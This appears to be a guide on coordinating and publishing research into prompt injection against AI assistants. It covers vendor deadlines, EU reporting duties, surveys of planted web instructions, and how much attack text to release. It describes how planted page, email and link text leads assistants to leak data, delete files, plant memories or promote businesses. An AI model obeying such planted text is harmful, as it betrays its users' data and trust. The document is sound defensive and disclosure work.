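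Suppose, in the earlier formula, that the vendor has only a 50% chance of meeting a 90-day deadline, would need another 180 days if it missed, and would have taken 180 days with no deadline. The condition becomes 90*a* > 90*b*, so the deadline is better only if the weakness does less harm per day when public than when secret. These values are invented, but they are plausible for a vendor asked to stop its model from following planted text.

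The deadline may still be justified if publication reduces the daily harm. That could happen if users switch off the feature or keep it away from sensitive accounts, and if the researcher withholds the payload. The number of users who would do this is unknown, and the three cases provide no measure of it.

The researcher can also attach the deadline to a fix the vendor is able to make, such as stopping summaries from loading images from outside servers. The vendor can often do this quickly, though the product loses some functionality, and a deadline for it works much as it does for ordinary software. The argument for deadlines therefore holds for fixes that limit the consequences of planted content. It is much weaker for the assistant's underlying tendency to obey that content, which may be impossible to fix.

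### Four possible outcomes

As the proposed date approaches, the researcher's next step depends on what the vendor has done. The procedure below combines rules from the published policies with lessons from the three cases.

| Vendor's response | Next step | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Repeat the test in new wording, most recently on the day before publication | Within days for a hosted service; after about 30 days if users have to install an update |
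| Partly fixed | Send the version that still works and ask for a named change by a named date | On the original date, or after one extension |
| Refused | Ask for the reason in writing and give a week's notice | When the notice ends, unless the researcher has promised to wait |
| Silent | Write again after 7 days, try another contact after 15 and bring in a coordinator by day 30 | Day 45 if the vendor never answered; the original date if it answered once and then stopped |

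To confirm a fix, the researcher needs enough clean runs to trust the result and a test that still lets the planted text reach the model. If the vendor has removed the harmful consequence, the case can count as fixed even though the model still follows some planted text, as long as the published account says so. Publishing is still useful after a fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out that without a CVE, scanning software won't warn people who are still running a vulnerable version.

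**Partly fixed.** Mindgard judges a fix by how well it holds up, whatever its method, and may keep a case open if simple rewording defeats it. This is a sensible test for planted content. A new filter that blocks one sentence shouldn't restart the deadline, because the vendor could postpone publication indefinitely by making a series of small changes. An extension is reasonable when the vendor has identified what failed and has limited the damage in the meantime. Aim's decision to keep waiting in May 2025 meets the first condition because Microsoft had found the additional problems itself. When the extension ends, the researcher can publish what users should avoid without explaining how to defeat the partial fix.

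If a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't issue a patch, the team immediately makes the report public, marks it "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. The team reasons that a report needs no secrecy if it doesn't describe a security weakness. This policy gives vendors a reason to think before they refuse, and the team says it has improved vendors' reviews. An independent researcher should give the vendor a week's notice before publishing, so that a reviewer who may have misunderstood the report can correct the mistake without restarting the process. GitHub reversed a refusal of this kind on one of Guan's findings.

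Researchers need to take more care when a vendor refuses a report as out of scope. Users are still at risk when a vendor excludes prompt injection from its bounty, and the exclusion doesn't mean the vendor considers the weakness harmless. The refusal determines when the researcher may publish, but it doesn't make the payload safer to print. If the vendor's safe harbor requires written permission before publication, a researcher who publishes without it may lose that protection. Asking for permission in the same message as the notice at least creates a clear record.

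Under its *Disclosure Policy*, the security company modzero publishes after 14 days if a vendor ignores several attempts at contact. That is too short for an easily copied attack on a product that people use for private mail, because the messages may have gone to the wrong team. CERT/CC's 45 days leaves time to try a second contact and involve a coordinator.

xAI's response to Adversa doesn't quite fit the usual definition of silence. HiddenLayer and Mindgard treat a vendor as unresponsive if it never acknowledges the report, so a single automatic reply could be enough to avoid the shorter deadline. The researcher can prevent this by asking for something specific, such as whether the vendor has reproduced the result, and treating 30 days without an answer as silence. From then on the original date stands, and the vendor can't use a late reply alone to move it.

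### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Vendors may also have to tell the authorities about a weakness before the agreed publication date. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products if attackers are actively exploiting them. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or another remedy becomes available. The reports go through one platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month.

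A researcher's demonstration on a test account doesn't trigger these duties. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. If the rules had applied in 2025, Microsoft would probably not have had to report EchoLeak, because nobody had found evidence of attacks.

The Act covers some hosted AI services. It applies to software and hardware products, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs for one of its functions. Comet seems to qualify because people install it and its assistant depends on Perplexity's servers. A phone app for Grok would probably qualify for the same reason. A chatbot that people use only through a website generally falls outside the Act, although its provider may have separate duties under NIS2. The same weakness could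 therefore be reportable in an assistant's app but not on its website.

The Act requires the manufacturer to notify the authorities. Independent researchers may do so voluntarily. If researchers find signs of real attacks, such as a stranger's page carrying instructions written for the same product, they should send them to the vendor immediately, even if the rest of the report isn't ready. The vendor can compare them with its logs, and if it finds that an attack succeeded, the 24-hour reporting period begins.

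## Publishing without supplying attackers

When the publication date arrives, the researcher still has to decide how much of the planted text to print. Copying a payload takes no programming skill, but whether attackers do it is an empirical question. Several companies and research groups searched the live web for planted instructions in 2025 and 2026.

### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The team first looked for well-known phrases, such as ones that address any AI reading the page. It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether the passage fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

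Most of the matches from a simple phrase search were harmless. Many came from research papers, teaching material and security articles that quote attacks to explain them. The real instructions included pranks, requests to add context to a summary, attempts to keep AI systems away, and boasts meant to promote a business in AI answers. A few were malicious. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes some instructions for the model to collect IP addresses and login details and email them to the attacker, and others to delete the user's files.

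The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so this could be a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. This suggests that publication had not yet supplied many attackers with working prompts, at least on ordinary websites. But the search began with known phrases, so it would have missed a copied payload that didn't contain one. It also used Common Crawl, which contains no private email and little social media. EchoLeak arrived by email, and someone who copied it to attack a particular company would have no reason to put it on a public page.

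### What shared wording shows

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers. After checking the matches, partly in groups, they confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl data, 57% of the matches were something else, such as a tutorial.

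The team grouped instructions that used mostly the same words into 363 templates, and just 54 of these covered 95% of the cases. Much of this repetition came from single websites, so it is weak evidence that people copy published attacks. Of the ten templates found on the most pages, six appeared on five or fewer hosts (a host is roughly one website), and four of those six appeared on only one. A site owner who adds an instruction to every page can produce thousands of copies without borrowing from anyone. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts. Almost exactly as many hosts sent an instruction in an unusual server header called X-LLM, so these may be the same cases, perhaps from one operator or one piece of shared software.

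The method was also more likely to find wording that was already public, because the team took its phrases from research papers, industry reports and articles such as Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection*, then added variations. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed new or disguised instructions.

Dates give some evidence that research isn't the main source of planted instructions. The Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, had year-old copies of 8,620 of the affected pages, and 66% of those copies already contained planted instructions. Unless the owners later replaced the text, the instructions on those pages can't have come from research published in 2025. *Hidden prompts in HTML*, from the web-data company Dataprovider, dates the growth of the most common phrase to July 2024. It connects the growth with AI browsers, but the two it names, Comet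 and Atlas, weren't released until 2025.

The clearest case of copying began with a protest. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Bailey objects to AI companies taking his writing without permission. He published a hidden instruction for his own site that tells a model to print the name of a vegetable an enormous number of times, in the hope of wasting the company's money. In Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well*, another web developer credits Bailey with the idea and asks for a sea shanty instead. A version of the vegetable instruction that Bailey and Bell quote in the first post is identical to one that the 2025 web search found on a live page. That page may have been Bailey's own, but even if it wasn't, the instruction came from a web designer's blog, not a security test.

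Forcepoint's researchers see more organized activity. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes instructions on ten live sites, with aims that range from promoting the owner to making an agent pay $5,000. He suggests that one is a widely distributed test payload, which attackers use to find vulnerable systems before they send something more harmful. He doesn't say how many other sites carry the same text. The code hides a paragraph from both sight and screen readers (programs that read pages aloud), and the sea shanty's author hid his text the same way. A developer who copied the trick from a blog seems at least as likely as an attacker testing for targets. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

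Most of the instructions on live pages also work poorly. In the 5,200 summarization trials for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the highest success rate for any combination of model class and page format was 8% (24 of 300 runs), for small models given plain text. The commercial models whose size isn't public followed the instructions in 5 of 800 runs. These results are weak evidence about the danger of printing a researcher's payload, because researchers usually publish an instruction that works, while most website owners never find out whether theirs does.

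### Copying when it pays

Marketing provides stronger evidence that people adopt a technique once somebody has packaged it. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to plant recommendations. Typically, a button offering an AI summary opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, the assistant has less reason to distrust it than text on a page.

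Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names a second tool, AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links. The makers promote these tools to marketers as a way to get cited in AI answers. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 31 companies used them. It counted attempts rather than successes, and it could no longer reproduce some behavior that people had reported earlier.

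Researchers knew about this kind of link before Microsoft's report. The security company Tenable reported one to OpenAI in April 2025 and described it in *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*. Nothing shows that the marketing tools came from Tenable's work. Most major assistants accept prompts through a web address, so a marketer could have noticed the possibility independently.

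Google's finding and Microsoft's are compatible. A company that plants a recommendation needs a button on its own website and probably sees little legal risk, while a data thief needs a server, a victim who uses a vulnerable product and a way to profit from the stolen data. The counts from the October 2025 web archive and the two scanning services fit this explanation. In them, 1,521 instructions tried to influence reputations and only 13 tried to steal data.

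Vendors are least likely to accept reports about payloads that promote the page containing them, even though ordinary businesses are most likely to copy this kind. A researcher who has found unusually effective promotional wording should therefore be as careful with it as with a data leak.

### Why exploit code is a poor guide

People have argued for decades about whether publishing exploit code for ordinary software leads to attacks. The question is easier to study for ordinary software than for AI systems. An exploit for one flaw usually has to send a particular kind of data to a particular program, so network sensors can often recognize and date an attempt. Researchers can then compare the number of attacks before and after publication, or between flaws with and without public code.

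Both comparisons can mislead. People tend to write exploits for the flaws most worth attacking, which attackers would target anyway. Publication also often coincides with a patch, which a skilled attacker can study to find the flaw without a published exploit. A rise in attacks after publication may therefore have several causes.

Attacks that use planted content are harder to track than attacks that use exploit code. Many of the weaknesses have no CVE to search for, the wording can change completely, and usually only the vendor can see whether an attack succeeded. Published exploit code can save an attacker weeks of skilled work, while a published paragraph of planted text may save only an afternoon of trial and error. Publishing the paragraph therefore helps a capable attacker less, but it also lets people who couldn't have used exploit code carry out the attack.

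A researcher could study reuse more directly by putting a distinctive, harmless string in every published example and searching later web archives for it. A careful attacker would remove the string, so the count would be a minimum. It would still be better evidence of reuse than a count of a phrase that thousands of people use.

### The case for printing everything

A complete example lets other companies test their own products, which is particularly useful when companies that never received a report may have the same weakness. It also makes a finding harder for the vendor to dismiss, because anyone can repeat it. OpenAI initially marked Permiso's report as not reproducible, so Permiso had reason to want outsiders to be able to check its finding.

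Replication needs detail too, because small changes in wording can change the success rate several-fold, as Nestaas and colleagues found in their tests with invented cameras. If a second team writes its own payload from a description and it fails, nobody will know whether the product has improved or the new wording was worse.

Published examples have already helped defenders. The people who searched the 1.2 billion addresses built their phrase list partly from public demonstrations. They would have had fewer phrases to search for if earlier researchers had released only descriptions.

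### The case for withholding the text

If the vendor hasn't limited what the product can do after it reads planted text, publishing a working payload helps attackers immediately. Even after a fix, the payload may work in another vendor's product.

Publication is also irreversible. Willison, discussing Brave's report on hidden text in screenshots, repeats the steps that Comet followed in the demonstration. Such commentary is normal and useful, but it means the steps would still be available even if Brave removed them from its own page.

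The evidence on whether attackers reuse published techniques is mixed. As of early 2026, Google had found little sign that data thieves were using published prompts on websites, which weakens the case for secrecy. But marketers adopted a packaged technique widely enough for Microsoft to notice it in email. A sensible compromise is to publish what defenders need most and withhold the part that would save an attacker the most work.

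Withholding the wording of an attack doesn't always make it hard to copy. It helped with Adversa's attack on Grok, which depended on getting the model to decrypt its own instructions, so anyone without the payload still had real work to do. But ERNW found that Firefox put a page's whole title into the prompt, and anyone who knew that could write the rest, so the published description revealed most of the attack. In a case like that, waiting until the vendor has fixed the weakness protects users much more than removing a few words.

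### Four levels of release

| Level | What readers get | What defenders can do | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | The product, the route into it, the consequence and the success rate | Check their own designs and write a test | Write a payload and make it work |
| Redacted text | The original wording without certain names, addresses or sentences | Recognize similar text | Fill the gaps |
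| Inert marker version | A page that makes a harmless marker appear | Test at once whether a product follows planted text | Replace the harmless request and find a harmful consequence |
| Complete page | Everything the researcher used | Repeat the original test | Change the destination |

While a serious weakness is unfixed, researchers should publish only a description of it. The description should include which feature users should avoid and which design decision other vendors should check. Adversa published its Grok finding this way.

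Redaction can protect companies better than it protects users. Microsoft replaced company names with placeholders and illustrated the technique with a fictional website, so readers can't blame or visit a particular business. But Microsoft still published the sentence that manipulates the AI system, and an attacker would have changed the name anyway. Redaction protects users only if the missing part is hard to reconstruct.

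The team that searched the October 2025 archive released its data at two levels. The public version includes the instructions and the team's labels but omits the website addresses, because publishing them could draw unwanted attention to the owners. Researchers who need the full data can apply through a form and explain their purpose. The team also gave its findings to model providers and shared the instructions with companies that build defenses. This kind of vetting works for a university group with a known name. An independent researcher may lack both the time to judge applicants and a way to verify who they are, and can ask a coordinator or an established research group to hold the material instead.

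An inert version of an attack keeps the route but replaces the harmful request. Tenable printed a link whose prompt told ChatGPT to remember to give the same one-word answer from then on. It altered the start of the address so that nobody could follow the link by accident. The example makes the problem easy to understand without sending anyone's data anywhere. But a reader who repaired and opened the link might have had to delete the instruction from ChatGPT's memory, so a marker that appears once and leaves nothing behind would be better.

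An inert version proves only that the product follows planted text. To support a stronger claim, such as that the product leaked data, the researcher can describe the evidence, including the server log and the number of runs. Any link in the example can use example.com, which is reserved for documentation, so nobody can buy it.

Permiso chose the fullest level of disclosure for ChatGPhish. Its post includes three versions of the planted text and the addresses of an outside domain, a storage bucket and a shortened link. Readers could use these details to check the claim, but attackers could also use them to send users to a fake login page, and the post's timeline doesn't record a fix. Anyone who asks an assistant to summarize the post also gives it three sets of planted instructions on how to write summaries.

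An inert version would have met most of Permiso's needs. It could have added a plainly worded test line and a link to example.com, with the false security alert shown only in the screenshots. Vendors and independent testers could still have confirmed that planted text produced a working link, but they would have had to write their own image test, which takes a competent developer a few minutes.

Showing the planted instruction as an image is a smaller precaution. It keeps the words away from assistants and scanners that read only text, but anyone can retype them, and Brave's work on screenshots shows that some assistants read images too. An image also excludes blind readers unless the author adds a text description, which should explain the instruction without repeating it.

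Publishing the complete page is easiest to justify after the vendor has removed the harmful consequence, the researcher has confirmed the change, and the makers of similar products have had a chance to test their own. Even then, there is no reason to print it unless it lets readers do something they couldn't do with the inert version.

### Retiring the test page

Once the retest is over and the account is public, the researcher can retire the test page for good.

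1. Remove the planted text everywhere it appears. Besides the visible page, this includes comments, descriptions of images, data written for search engines, and server headers. The October 2025 search found more than half of its instructions in headers, where an owner who only edits the page won't see them. It also found 284 in files that describe a whole site, such as sitemaps.

2. Leave a short, dated notice at the same address. It should say that the page was part of a security test, when the test ran, who ran it and how to contact them. It should not repeat the instructions or the false claim, since Germain's own account of his hot-dog hoax may have helped to keep it alive. "The company described here never existed" corrects the record without repeating what the page claimed about it. The server can send the notice with status code 410, which tells search engines that the original page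 is gone for good.

3. Keep the domain registered. Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply a stranger can buy an expired domain that other people's software still contacts. If a write-up or a vendor's test still contains the old address, the new owner can decide what those visitors receive. The same applies to every outside address in the payload, including storage buckets and shortened links. Putting the test on a domain the researcher intends to keep anyway avoids an extra bill every year.

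4. Ask for cached copies to be cleared. The large search engines have forms for reporting outdated results, and the vendor can clear its own stored copy if the researcher gives it the exact address. Web archives are harder. The Internet Archive had copies of 95% of the affected Common Crawl pages from about three months before the October 2025 snapshot, and people who have downloaded a Common Crawl archive keep their copies whatever happens to the original. According to Google, Common Crawl skips sites that tell crawlers to stay out. Blocking its crawler by name before the test begins, while leaving the product's fetcher alone, is therefore more effective than asking for a deletion afterwards.

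5. Keep a private archive. It should contain every version of the page, the complete outputs, the server logs and the correspondence with the vendor. The researcher can publish a hash of the files, a short code calculated from their contents that changes if anyone alters them. If a dispute arises later, an outside expert can examine the archive and confirm that it matches the published code. IP addresses of strangers in the logs should go as soon as nobody needs them.

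A last check a month later is worthwhile. The researcher can search for the marker, ask the tested product about the invented subject, and load the old address from another network. If the marker still appears in an answer, a copy is still stored somewhere.

### What abandoned pages do

An assistant that reads an abandoned page can still follow its instructions or repeat its invented facts, as happened with Germain's hula-hooping police officers. The person who asked has no way of knowing that the experiment is over. If the page enters an archive that developers use for training, a future model may also output the page's marker without reading any planted text, which would spoil a later test that reused the marker.

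Makers of security scanners look for the same phrases that researchers plant and writers quote, and Sewani says that matching phrases can't tell these uses apart. His post lists ten websites, and Forcepoint says its product blocks addresses of this kind. One site had hidden an instruction to credit its author and fill the summary with mentions of cows. Sewani treats this as an attack, although it may have been mostly a joke. A forgotten test page could be treated the same way, and company networks might then block the researcher's other work too.

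Abandoned tests can also distort the evidence about real attacks. Google illustrated its malicious data-theft category with a page whose owner, it said, was running an experiment. It doesn't say how many of the malicious cases were experiments, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 32% rise came from attackers. The reviewers of the October 2025 data had a similar problem, because they counted text as planted if it worked as an instruction to an automated system, and a well-made test page meets that definition.

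A notice can help later researchers sort such pages if it has a date and a name they can check. An explanation that appears only after someone finds the hidden text is less convincing. Search Engine Journal reports that a litigant hid instructions in a court filing and afterwards called it an "audit" of whether the court used AI. The judge held that the attempt's failure didn't excuse it.
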